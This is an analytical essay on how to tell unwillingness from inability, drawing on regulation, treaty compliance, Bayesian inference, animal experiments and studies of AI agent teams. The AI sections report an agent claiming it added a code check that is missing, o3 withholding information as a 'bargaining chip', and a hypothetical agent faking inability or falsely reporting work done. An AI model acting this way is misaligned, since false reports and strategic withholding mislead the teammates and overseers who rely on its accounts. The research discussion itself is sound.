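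The pyramid has a larger weakness when the problem is inability. A firm that doesn't know how to comply will keep failing after the friendly visit, the warning letter and the rising fines, which looks like defiance from outside. Revoking the licence may still be right if a nursing home cannot keep its residents safe, but it is a waste if a month of training would have solved the problem. Regulators who use the pyramid therefore need to check whether a firm can comply before each step up.

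The evidence in the book that escalation works is thin. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group that Ayres and Braithwaite call "benign big guns", which had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or stopping production on oil rigs, but hardly ever used them. That fits the idea that regulators can be gentle when they have a strong threat in reserve. But these agencies may instead have been too timid or too friendly with industry to act, and Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data cannot measure how well each agency achieved its goals. A proper test would compare similar firms under escalating, consistently strict and consistently lenient regulators.

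### Why do states break treaties?

Scholars of treaties have the same disagreement about causes, but there the stakes are higher and no regulator stands above the parties. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states seldom break treaties deliberately to gain an advantage. They trace most apparent breaches to three other causes and suggest a remedy for each.

- Ambiguity. Negotiators often settle on vague wording because they can't agree on anything more precise, and governments later read it differently in good faith. Better procedures for settling disputes would help.
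- Limited capacity. A government may lack the money, expertise or officials to do what it promised. It needs technical and financial assistance.
- Delay. Large social and economic changes take years, so a state that is on its way to complying may look like a violator in the meantime. Openness about what each state is doing should bring policies into line over time.

Their clearest example of limited capacity is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It required members to report each year how much of these chemicals they consumed. Four years after the signing, only about half had fully complied. A group of experts found that the great majority of the states that had not reported were developing countries. Most of these could not report without technical help, so sanctions against them would have made no sense.

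Chayes and Chayes accept that some breaches are deliberate and describe a way to expose them. The other parties ask the suspected violator to explain itself, then deal with its excuses one at a time, by clarifying the rule or offering help, until it complies or no innocent explanation is left. Their main example is the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. A 1972 treaty allowed early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards. This one stood 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. The Soviet government said for years that it was for tracking objects in space, but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove it. The United States had also tied progress on future arms agreements to the outcome, which makes the case weaker evidence for persuasion.

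Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that a good record of compliance is weak evidence of whether treaties need enforcement. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district and in a district that made no cuts, finds no difference, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. States also choose which treaties to attempt, and will rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect everyone to break.

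On this view, what matters is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues argue that most treaties are shallow. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying emissions, for example, came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified. Chayes and Chayes use the protocol to show that states fail to comply through inability, but their critics see it as an example of states complying because it required little change. Both can be right, since the first claim is about the reports and the second is about the emissions.

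### The tariff model

Downs and colleagues use a model of two trading states to show why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Without a treaty, each state charges a 100 per cent tariff on the other's goods. A treaty cuts both tariffs by the same amount. Each state benefits from the other's cut but would do even better by keeping its own tariff high, so in any single period they face a prisoner's dilemma. If one cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a set number of periods, and both return to high tariffs.

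Let *g* be what a state gains by cheating for one period, and *b* what it gains in each period from a treaty that both sides keep. The model uses a discount factor of 0.95, which means that a benefit in the next period counts for 95 per cent of the same benefit now. A punishment lasting *n* periods deters cheating if

*g* ≤ *b* × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ).

The sum in brackets is 0.95 for one period of punishment, about 1.85 for two and 19 for a punishment that never ends. But as the treaty gets deeper, the gain from cheating, *g*, grows faster than the treaty's benefits, *b*. Under the payoff formula in the paper's appendix, *g* rises with the square of the cut, so doubling the cut quadruples the gain from cheating.

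In Downs and colleagues' example, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs two periods of punishment, because one would leave cheating profitable. Longer punishments support deeper cuts, but each extra period adds less because it comes later. Even endless punishment supports a cut of only 37.19 per cent, which leaves both tariffs at about 63 per cent. Both states would like a deeper cut, but neither could trust the other to keep to it. The length of the punishment depends on what the cheater stands to gain, so it may be longer or shorter than the harm to the victim would seem to justify.

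The figure of 37.19 per cent depends on the payoffs and the discount factor, so it isn't an estimate for any real pair of countries. The model also leaves out refusal and inability. Both states have accepted the treaty and can always set whatever tariff they like, so every failure in the model is a defection. The model shows what enforcement a treaty needs if defection is the danger, but not how often that is the case.

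### What each side establishes

Downs and colleagues turn to cases for evidence. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, an ambitious agreement to limit warships, allowed battle cruisers to be converted into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers came out closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced. Neither vague wording nor lack of skill explains ships like these, although vague wording did cause some of the treaty's disputes. In fisheries, rich countries were often the main violators of catch limits, although they could have afforded to monitor their fleets. Trade agreements became stricter as their enforcement became stronger, which is what the model predicts.

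These cases, which Downs and colleagues present as counterexamples and not as a representative sample, show that deliberate breach is not negligible, but they do not show that it is typical. Downs and colleagues also concede that some deep arms agreements around the end of the Cold War had no enforcement provisions. They doubt that these treaties were as deep as they looked, because the Soviet system whose behaviour the treaties changed was collapsing anyway.

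The evidence on the other side is no more systematic. Chayes and Chayes say that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, and that their working assumption is that states tend to comply. They base their claim that wilful breach is infrequent mostly on general familiarity with foreign affairs. They do show that some states fail to comply for reasons that punishment can't fix, as in the case of the Montreal reports.

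Both sides cite oil tankers as support. From 1954, treaties limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but captains widely ignored the limits. In 1978, governments switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water, which kept oil out of the water. Compliance was soon almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes stress that inspectors could easily check the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because the new rule made breaches both easy to see and expensive, we can't tell from this case which change improved compliance. The case does suggest that many of the earlier breaches were defections, since operators who had ignored the old limits met a more expensive requirement once they had reason to.

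Later researchers largely accepted that compliance and cooperation differ. Putnam (2020), in *Resurrecting Compliance in Assessing Law's Impact on Behavior*, a draft book chapter, says many of them stopped studying compliance and measured behaviour directly. A state can comply without changing anything, if the treaty only requires what it already did, or improve a great deal and still not comply. Chayes and Chayes themselves note that members of the international whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Putnam thinks the shift went too far, because nobody can judge whether a law affects behaviour without some idea of what the law requires, and those requirements change as governments and courts interpret them.

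The point about selection is the most useful part of the debate for judging why a state failed. If most past treaties were shallow, they gave members little reason to cheat, and a large share of the failures may well have come from confusion or inability. A government that assumed the same proportions under a much stricter treaty would expect too few defectors. This is like continuing to help in the worked example when the chance of defection has risen from 0.3 to 0.71.

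Stricter treaties can also leave more states unable to comply, which Downs and colleagues do not consider. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but cutting sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent requires it to pass laws, train inspectors and change what power stations and drivers do, and a larger cut would require more of each. A state that misses a demanding target may have been more tempted to cheat, or may have found the task too hard. Governments drafting such a treaty should therefore include both money for assistance and penalties for states that could comply but choose not to.

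## Can behaviour alone show which kind of agent one faces?

Behaviour can narrow the possibilities, but only if the observer sees the agent in a situation where defectors, refusers and incapable agents would act differently. A missing file, for example, is weak evidence of which kind of agent one faces, because all three would fail to deliver it.

Bayes' rule gives exactly how much an observation should change a belief. The observer starts with a prior probability for each explanation and multiplies it by a likelihood, the probability of the observation if that explanation is true. The observer then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

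### Silence and self-interest

Suppose the agent waiting for the file starts with the probabilities from the earlier worked example, 0.3 for defection, 0.2 for refusal and 0.5 for inability. It sends a second request and gets no answer. It estimates that a defector or an incapable teammate would stay silent nine times out of ten, and that a refuser always would. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of silence gives 0.27, 0.20 and 0.45. Dividing these by their sum, 0.92, gives 0.29, 0.22 and 0.49, so the agent's beliefs have barely changed.

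Suppose that, instead of asking again, the agent learns that the teammate sent the same kind of file to a paying customer this morning. A defector would very likely have done that, because it withholds files only when sharing doesn't benefit it. A refuser might have, depending on what it objects to. An incapable teammate probably could not have done it without help.

| | Defector | Refuser | Incapable |
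|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood of silence | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Belief after silence | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Likelihood of doing the task for profit | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Belief after seeing that instead | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The second observation is informative because a defector is nine times as likely as an incapable teammate to produce it. Silence is equally likely from both, so the odds of defection against inability stay at three to five however often it recurs. After ten unanswered requests, the probabilities would be 0.22 for defection, 0.42 for refusal and 0.36 for inability. The probability of refusal has doubled, but even that rise is doubtful, because the calculation treats each silence as independent evidence. A teammate with a broken inbox will miss all ten requests for the same reason, and in that case ten silences provide little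 more evidence than one.

If the teammate had turned the paying customer away, the likelihoods would be 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, and the agent's belief in inability would rise to 0.73. With the invented payoffs used earlier to compare responses, an agent that waits to see how the teammate treats the customer can expect about 4.5, compared with 2.6 if it acts at once. This gain of about 1.9 is a little under half of what it would gain by knowing the cause for certain.

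The calculation depends on likelihoods that the observer has to supply. If an incapable teammate had a 30 per cent chance of serving the customer instead of 10 per cent, the belief in defection would reach only 0.56. The inference also assumes that a teammate able to do one task could do the other. A teammate may be allowed to send files to customers but not to share them inside the team, in which case the sale is no evidence that it could have helped. Finally, Bayes' rule divides belief only among the explanations listed. If the network lost the file, all three are wrong, but one of them will still come out as the most probable.

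### An agent that infers motives

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built a simulated player that makes this kind of inference after every move. A theory of mind is the ability to work out what others want and believe from what they do. The player, which they call the Bayesian Reciprocator, chooses whichever action gives it the highest utility, defined as

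Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ Rⱼ.

Here Rᵢ is player *i*'s own payoff, Rⱼ is the payoff of another player *j*, and Bᵢⱼ is the probability that *i* assigns to *j* also being a Bayesian Reciprocator. Player *i* gives *j*'s payoff the same weight as its own if it is sure that *j* is a Bayesian Reciprocator, and no weight if it is sure that *j* is not.

One game that illustrates this has two players, Alice and Bob. On their turn, a player may pay 1 to give the other 3, or keep everything. For a reciprocator, giving is worth −1 + 3B, so it gives whenever B is above one third. The model starts B at one half, so two reciprocators begin by cooperating. The other half of the initial belief is divided among the other types in the simulation. In the simplest version, these are a selfish type, which values only its own payoff, and an altruistic type, which always values everyone's payoff equally.

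The model also allows for mistakes when it updates beliefs. Suppose a player does the opposite of what it intends 5 per cent of the time. A selfish Alice would then keep on the first turn with probability 0.95, whereas a reciprocator or an altruist would do so only by mistake, with probability 0.05. If Alice keeps, Bob's belief that she is a reciprocator falls from 0.5 to 0.09, and he stops giving. If she keeps after a long partnership has raised his belief to 0.9, that belief falls only to 0.47. This is still above one third, so Bob continues to give and treats the lapse as a probable mistake. His response to a lapse therefore depends on the evidence he already has, whereas tit-for-tat responds to every lapse in the same way.

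It is harder to recognise when a partner has a good reason to withhold. Suppose Bob kept on his turn, perhaps by mistake, and Alice, who saw this, now keeps on hers. If she is a reciprocator, her belief in him has dropped to 0.09, so she would keep. Keeping is now as likely from a reciprocator as from a selfish player, and unlikely only from an altruist, so Bob's belief that she is a reciprocator should rise from 0.5 to about 0.66. To make this inference, Bob has to model what Alice believes about him. If he considers only her action, he will conclude that she is probably selfish. An agent that cannot model its partner's beliefs about it will mistake a conditional cooperator's retaliation for exploitation, and may retaliate in turn.

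In principle Bob would also have to model what Alice thinks he thinks about her, and so on without end. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by assuming that both players know which events they have both seen. Bob can then work out Alice's beliefs by asking what an outsider who had seen only those events would conclude.

The Bayesian Reciprocator was tested in simulated evolution, in which players copy types that earn more. The games varied constantly in costs, benefits and number of options. With an error rate of 2.5 per cent, the reciprocator became the most common type when each pair met at least three times. With nine meetings per pair, it beat the selfish type as long as the error rate stayed below 30 per cent. It also did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat and other simple strategies. The simple strategies that cooperate broke down when errors exceeded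 10 per cent, while the reciprocator still won at two to three times that rate.

It tolerated misperception much less well. When players never met the same partner twice and judged one another only by watching, the selfish type took over once 7.5 per cent of observations were wrong. Observers who have seen different things form different opinions of a player, but each assumes that the others saw the same thing, so the method for working out another player's beliefs gives wrong answers.

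The simulations also include two types whose behaviour differs only in certain settings. A reciprocator soon recognises a selfish partner but takes much longer to tell another reciprocator from an altruist, because both begin by giving. It learns faster when it can watch a partner deal with third parties, since only an altruist keeps giving to a player that everyone knows is selfish. Once the reciprocator is certain that a partner is an unconditional altruist, it puts no weight on that partner's payoff and has no reason to give anything back.

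The model has no type for a player that is unable to give, which is a large gap for telling defection from inability. Its candidate types differ in their motives or fixed strategies, and all of them can always give. After one turn in the example above, the model would assign a probability of 0.86 that a player unable to give is selfish. The allowance for mistakes doesn't help, because it assumes that errors are occasional and unrelated, whereas a missing permission prevents giving every time. Adding an "incapable" type would help only a little, since selfish and incapable players both keep when giving would lower their own payoff.

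Gifts that leave the giver no worse off would better separate selfish players from incapable ones. In the varied games, more than a third of the possible transfers are of this kind. A selfish player is indifferent to these transfers and makes some of them because the model breaks ties at random, while an incapable player makes none. The test would fail against a spiteful player, which would rather give nothing even then.

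### What no amount of watching can settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation can make up for a poor starting list of types. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function *R* assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the agent wants to take it. The planner *p* turns *R* into behaviour, and includes all the agent's skill, errors and biases. So p(R) = π, where π is the agent's complete pattern of behaviour. The observer sees π and wants to find *R*.

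The first result has a one-line proof. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, since a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour anyway. Observation therefore can't rule out any reward function. Collecting more data can't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

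Applied to the teammate that never sends its file, the result means that each of these descriptions fits everything it does.

| What the teammate wants | How it pursues that aim |
|---|---|
| To save computing time | Competently |
| To help the team | Badly, because it misjudges what would help |
| To use up as much computing time as possible | By always choosing the worst action for that purpose |
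| Nothing | It would behave in the same way whatever it wanted |

Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out the last two descriptions, implausible as they are. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The description on which the teammate wants nothing is very simple by this measure, because its program needs only a record of the behaviour and a few extra lines. Reversing both the aim and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish an agent that competently pursues an aim from one that has the opposite aim and consistently acts against it.

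A believable description, by contrast, is long because it has to specify how strong each of the agent's biases is in each situation. This claim about length is an informal argument, not a theorem, and the whole result assumes a reasonable choice of programming language. But the informal argument isn't needed to show the point that matters most here, that reversing an agent's aims and competence together makes its description barely more complex.

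The result covers only part of the problem of telling inability from unwillingness. The proof assumes that the observer knows the agent's surroundings, including which actions are open to it and what they lead to. An observer can check for obstacles outside the agent by looking at the teammate's access settings to see whether it has permission to share the file, or at its account to see whether it has any computing time left. The difficulty is with obstacles inside the agent, such as a lack of understanding or skill, which are part of the planner.

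### Which assumptions help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want or how rational they are, which observation alone cannot supply. The example with the paying customer relies on one such assumption, that a defector competently pursues its own profit. This is why the sale counts as evidence of defection, and without the assumption the figure of 0.9 has no basis.

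Machine learning researchers often assume that agents are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what is best for them and that the worse an option is, the less often they choose it by mistake. Under this assumption, an observer can infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour when its errors are random, but will infer the wrong ones when it repeats the same error. A teammate that misreads the instructions and puts every file in the wrong folder would appear to want the files there. Other researchers have assumed particular weaknesses, such as short-sighted planning, and estimated them together with the agent's preferences. This works better when the agent has one of the assumed weaknesses, but does not help when it has a different one.

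An observer can also look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player whose very strong hand could be beaten only by one unlikely pair of cards. Her opponent has been playing as if he held that pair. Instead of folding, she calls, so they compare hands. She may want the money and think, given the odds, that he probably doesn't have the pair. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he does have it. These opposite aims lead to the same move because each comes with a different belief about his cards.

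If she were a computer program, an observer could read the code. One version would calculate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate it from her opponent's behaviour and call if it was below one half. The observer would still have to assume that a variable labelled "chance of winning" actually represents that chance. With a human player, the observer could wait for a hand in which she knew what her opponent held. Her beliefs would then be clear, so her move would show what she wanted, provided that she plays competently. Likewise, the teammate's silence reveals more when the observer knows that it has read and understood the request.

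People judge one another's motives and competence all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they did not get from observation. But they also cite research in which Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently, so an agent's reputation for bad faith may depend partly on who is judging it.

### Infants, apes and dogs

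Experiments suggest that human infants and some other animals have some sensitivity to the difference between unwillingness and inability. In a study by Behne and colleagues (2005), an adult failed to give an infant a toy. Sometimes she was unwilling, and teased the infant with the toy or played with it herself. At other times she seemed willing but clumsy, and dropped it while passing it over. The infants didn't get the toy in either case, but from nine months of age they reached for it more and looked away more when the adult was unwilling.

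In 2004, Call, Hare and colleagues gave 12 zoo chimpanzees a similar problem in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*. An experimenter passed fruit to each chimpanzee through a hole in a transparent panel, but on some trials withheld it. In *unwilling* trials, the experimenter teased the animal with the food, ate it, or just stared at it. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, each of these had two *unable* counterparts in which the food moved, and the experimenter looked, in much the same way. The chimpanzees, which had no training for the task, produced more behaviours and left earlier when the experimenter was unwilling. The matched movements make it harder to explain this difference as a simple reaction to a hand moving backwards.

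Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023) report in *Unwilling or unable?* that chimpanzees begged and protested more at a teasing experimenter than at one whose way was blocked, but not significantly more than at a clumsy one. They left sooner with a teasing experimenter than with a clumsy one, but not significantly sooner than with a blocked one. Each measure separated teasing from only one of the two kinds of inability. The study tested 12 chimpanzees, so it could easily have missed a real difference, but its results do not show that chimpanzees sort people into the unwilling and the unable.

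Völter and colleagues ran larger tests with dogs, and announced their methods and predictions in advance. In the first experiment, 48 pet dogs each saw four trials of teasing, four of clumsy dropping and four in which a transparent strip blocked the holes in the panel. Each trial lasted 30 seconds, and the dog never got the food. When the experimenter teased them, the dogs spent more time away from her, looked away more, and sat or lay down more than when she was clumsy. Software that tracked their movements from eight cameras found the same pattern, so it was not due to biased human scoring.

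But the dogs left the experimenter most when the holes were blocked, even though she was plainly unable to feed them. If they were leaving because she seemed unwilling, they should have left more when she teased them. A simpler explanation is that they were estimating their chance of getting food, which is better with a clumsy person, who may succeed next time, than with a blocked hole. In the blocked trials the dogs also went more often to the side of the enclosure, where food might have fitted through the wire mesh. Sitting and lying down did follow the division between unwilling and unable, since the dogs did more of both in the teasing trials than in the clumsy or blocked trials.

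A second experiment, with 48 other dogs, had different people play the teasing and clumsy roles and made the two movements more alike. The dogs again stayed away longer from the teaser. When both people then stood in the open, 47 per cent of the dogs that chose went to the clumsy one first, which is no better than chance. The dogs also showed no preference for a bowl that the clumsy person pointed to, choosing it 46 per cent of the time. Either they had not formed a lasting opinion of the two people or they saw no reason to act on it.

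These experiments show that observers can use how an agent fails as well as the result. An agent that tries and fails usually leaves signs of the attempt, such as a dropped grape or, in the case of the missing file, a half-finished upload and an error message. Such signs would be more likely from an incapable teammate than from a defector, so by Bayes' rule they should shift the observer's beliefs away from defection and towards inability.

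Signs of inability are also easy to fake. The clumsy experimenters could have handed over the toy or the food but dropped it on purpose. The infants and animals responded to a convincing act, so the studies measure whether they notice signs of inability, not whether they can tell why the experimenter failed. A defector that knows how an observer judges failures could fake inability in the same way.

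### Reading the records of AI teams

Teams of AI agents leave far better records than people or animals do, often including every message and every command. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used such records to study why pairs of coding agents fail. In each of the 652 tasks, two agents must add different features to the same software. The features are compatible but usually require changes to overlapping code. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. The experimenters then combine the two sets of changes and test whether both features work.

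Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 per cent of the time, while a single agent that had to add both features succeeded about twice as often. Both models date from 2025 and have since been overtaken, so these rates are out of date, but the method of comparing the two conditions is still useful. The comparison shows that the agents could write code that their teams failed to deliver, which means that much of the shortfall can't be explained simply by a lack of coding skill. This is the same kind of evidence as the teammate's sale to a paying customer, although here neither condition offered more profit.

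Messages did not significantly raise the success rate, even though some agents spent a fifth of their steps on them. They did reduce direct clashes between the two sets of changes. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4 per cent of runs ended in a clash, compared with 51.5 per cent otherwise. In one case, two agents successfully agreed on who would edit which lines but still failed, because they never discussed which values their code should use. Neither seems to have noticed that anything was missing, and the groups that Li and colleagues tested had the same problem.

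To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues first had GPT-5 label the visible symptoms in all the failed runs, such as duplicated work, unanswered questions and broken promises. Identifying the underlying causes took more interpretation, so they read 50 failed runs themselves and assigned each to one of three causes.

| Cause | Share of 50 runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent explained its plan, and the other worked as if that code would not exist. |
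| Commitment | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised. |
| Communication | 26% | The agents failed to exchange information or to answer questions they needed settled. |

With only 50 runs, each share could easily be off by ten percentage points or more. The categories also describe what went wrong between the agents and do not correspond to defection, refusal and inability. In one of the communication failures, an agent asks its partner which approach it prefers and gets no reply. The system inserts each message into the other agent's next prompt, so the question probably wasn't lost in transit. It is still unclear whether the partner failed to see that the question mattered or had some reason not to answer it.

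The broken promises look most like defection. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines of the code and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing after the two agents' changes were combined. Its partner had relied on the report and could not verify it, because it had no access to the first agent's copy. Someone who read only the messages would think both agents had cooperated, and would have to compare the messages with the finished code to see which one failed. Assigning responsibility therefore requires a record of what the agents did as well as what they told each other.

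Khatua and colleagues describe all three causes as gaps in capability. The experiment's design supports this reading, since an agent gained nothing by leaving out code that its own feature needed. But distrust may explain some of the expectation failures. Khatua and colleagues suggest that developers train models to distrust claims they cannot check, because users may try to mislead them. An agent with that training may understand a teammate's honest account of its work but not believe it. Its problem would then be closer to the doubt that keeps a hunter from joining a stag hunt than to a lack of understanding. This suggestion is untested, and the runs would look the same whether the agent misunderstood its partner or distrusted it.

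Finding the responsible agent probably gets harder as teams grow. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four. Each extra agent adds another possible source of the failure and more messages in which one agent may have relied on another's mistake.

Reading broken promises as inability also depends on the agents having nothing to gain from breaking them. If two companies' agents worked on shared software, and each company paid for its own agent's computing time, an agent could save its company money by promising a code check, reporting it as done and never writing it. The record would contain the same promise, report and missing lines as if the agent had been unable to write the check.

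## Which tests separate inability from unwillingness?

An intervention test removes one possible obstacle and checks whether cooperation returns. The agent waiting for the file could get its teammate permission to share it. If the teammate lacked only permission, the file should then arrive. The agent could also offer to pay for the file, which should work if the teammate was holding back to save computing time.

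Trying each change separately can give four results.

| With permission alone | With payment alone | What probably held the file back |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives | Does not arrive | Inability. The teammate was willing but had no permission. |
| Does not arrive | Arrives | Unwillingness. The teammate could have sent the file all along. |
| Arrives | Arrives | A mixture. The teammate could have asked an administrator for permission but did not think it worth the trouble. |
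| Does not arrive | Does not arrive | Two obstacles, each enough to stop the file, or something that neither change affects. |

In the last case, the agent should try both changes together. If the file then arrives, the teammate lacked permission to send it and would have withheld it even with permission. If the file still doesn't arrive, the teammate may object to the report on principle, or may never have read the messages.

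A failed intervention proves little, because the reward may have been too small or the help may have been the wrong kind. A successful one can mislead if it changes two things at once. A reward of computing time may supply a resource that the teammate lacked, and any offer draws attention to a request the teammate may have overlooked. A reward can persuade both defectors and refusers, so its success doesn't show whether the teammate had accepted the arrangement. A teammate that knows it is being tested may also feign inability.

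The tester also needs a comparison, since the file might have arrived anyway. With people or firms, that means making the change for only some, chosen at random. With AI agents, the tester can start several copies of the same agent from the same point and change one thing for only some copies.

### Automating half of the exchange

Yadav and colleagues built such a test into their twenty-round game, played by ten copies of one language model. An agent that requests what it lacks in one round can normally submit the task in the next, so even the simple program that requests and shares everything completes only about 204 tasks.

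A group can fall short because its members don't send what others request, or because they fail to request what they need or to submit what they finish. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues ran two altered versions of the game. In one, software requests every missing piece from the agents listed as holding it, and the agents decide whether to send it. A low score in this version is supposed to indicate unwillingness to share. In the other, software truthfully answers every request, and the agents decide what to request and when to submit. A low score there is supposed to indicate a lack of competence.

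The table gives each model's output as a percentage of the simple program's, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Normal game | Automated requests | Automated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
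| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Gemini-2.5-Flash and o3 both did badly in the normal game, but for opposite reasons. Gemini-2.5-Flash did well once software made its requests, so it was willing to share but poor at asking. Automating o3's requests made no difference, but automating its answers raised its output to nearly the maximum, so it could evidently request information and submit tasks. Yadav and colleagues conclude that failure to share was the main limit on the performance of o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini.

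There was also almost no correlation between a model's general capability and its output (0.16), but eight models are too few to rule much out. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8.

### What the agents wrote, and what changed their behaviour

Before acting, each agent wrote private notes about its plans. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own needs first. They found such phrases in 39.3 per cent of o3's notes, 8.1 per cent of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market.

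Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes to the normal game. One added explicit instructions to request everything needed, send whatever others request and submit finished tasks immediately. Another paid the sender a $1,000 bonus for each piece shared, or 10 per cent of a task's value. The third hid other agents' revenues, public notices and the agent's own earlier notes. The table shows the average number of tasks completed.

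| Model | Normal game | Explicit instructions | Sharing bonus | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 | 137.3 | 117.1 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 | 123.0 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 | 137.3 | 118.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 | 162.8 | 161.8 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, which is consistent with o3 having been able but unwilling to share. Gemini-2.5-Pro already shared freely, and the bonus hardly affected it.

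GPT-5-mini is harder to classify because the tests disagree about why it fails to cooperate. The automated versions of the game suggested that it was competent but unwilling, yet explicit instructions helped it more than payment did. Yadav and colleagues cite this improvement as an example of how instructions help models that lack competence.

### Why did instructions help "unwilling" models?

The instructions covered requesting and submitting as well as sending, so they could raise output without making any agent more willing to share. o3's improvement seems to have come mostly this way. In the normal game, it submitted only 44.6 per cent of the tasks for which it already held all four pieces. With explicit instructions, this share rose to 73.3 per cent, while the share of requests that got a truthful answer fell from 60.1 to 56.5 per cent.

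Dividing the number of tasks completed by the share of finishable tasks submitted gives a rough count of the tasks o3 could have finished, which is about 77 in the normal game, 86 with instructions and 129 with the bonus. The instructions mainly got o3 to submit tasks it could already finish. The bonus increased the flow of information between agents, as it should if o3 had been withholding information, but it also raised the share of finishable tasks submitted to 77.4 per cent. A payment for sending information shouldn't by itself raise that share, so the bonus probably changed how o3 understood the game as well as its incentives.

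It is also unclear why o3 left finished work unsubmitted, since it submitted every task it could when software answered its requests. It may have distrusted the other agents. The prompt included a warning that agents could alter the values they sent, and that a task completed with altered information would earn less, so a suspicious agent might hold back a task while it checked the values. Yadav and colleagues did not test this explanation.

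GPT-5-mini already submitted 95.1 per cent of its finishable tasks in the normal game, so it had little to gain from advice about submitting. With instructions, it answered 62.0 per cent of requests, up from 45.4 per cent. An agent that withheld information for its own benefit would have no selfish reason to stop just because it was told to share. GPT-5-mini may not have realised that sharing immediately was the best way to raise the group's revenue. Or it may carry out a specific order more reliably than it pursues a general goal, even when the order follows from the goal.

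### Defection, refusal or a mistake about the game?

An agent that sends requests and submits tasks is taking part in the arrangement, so withholding in this game isn't refusal. It is defection if the agent gains by it. An agent gains nothing by withholding in a single exchange, but over twenty rounds, one that shares only with those who share with it might get its own requests answered sooner. In a group of hard bargainers, an agent that gives everything away at once could lose its influence over the others. A selfish agent may therefore have a reason to withhold, even though sending is free.

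But o3 may also have wrongly believed that it would lose information by sending it. In the prompt printed in the paper, agents are told to use a command to "transfer" information when someone requests it, but not that they keep a copy. A reader could easily conclude that sending a piece means giving it up. One of o3's notes closely fits that reading: "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need."

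If o3 believed this, it would have seen sending a piece as giving up something it might need. It could have discovered its mistake, because each agent sees a list of the information it holds, and a piece stays on the list after the agent sends it. But its failure to cooperate would still come from a lack of understanding, even though its notes read like a defector's. Bargaining was also a poor way to carry out its instructions, because giving a piece to an agent that needs it more can raise the group's revenue even if the sender loses it.

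To tell these explanations apart, the experimenters could add one sentence to the prompt saying that senders keep a copy, and change nothing else. If o3 then shared freely, it had misunderstood the rules. If it kept bargaining, they could add a second sentence saying that bargaining lowers the group's revenue. An agent that understood both points and still withheld information would be much closer to a defector. Until someone runs this test, "mistaken bargaining" describes o3's behaviour better than "defection".

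### The puzzle of o3-mini

Automating requests cut o3-mini's output from 50.4 to 17.2 per cent of the simple program's. If automation had only removed an obstacle, output should have stayed the same or risen, so it must have created a new difficulty. The low score is therefore poor evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to share.

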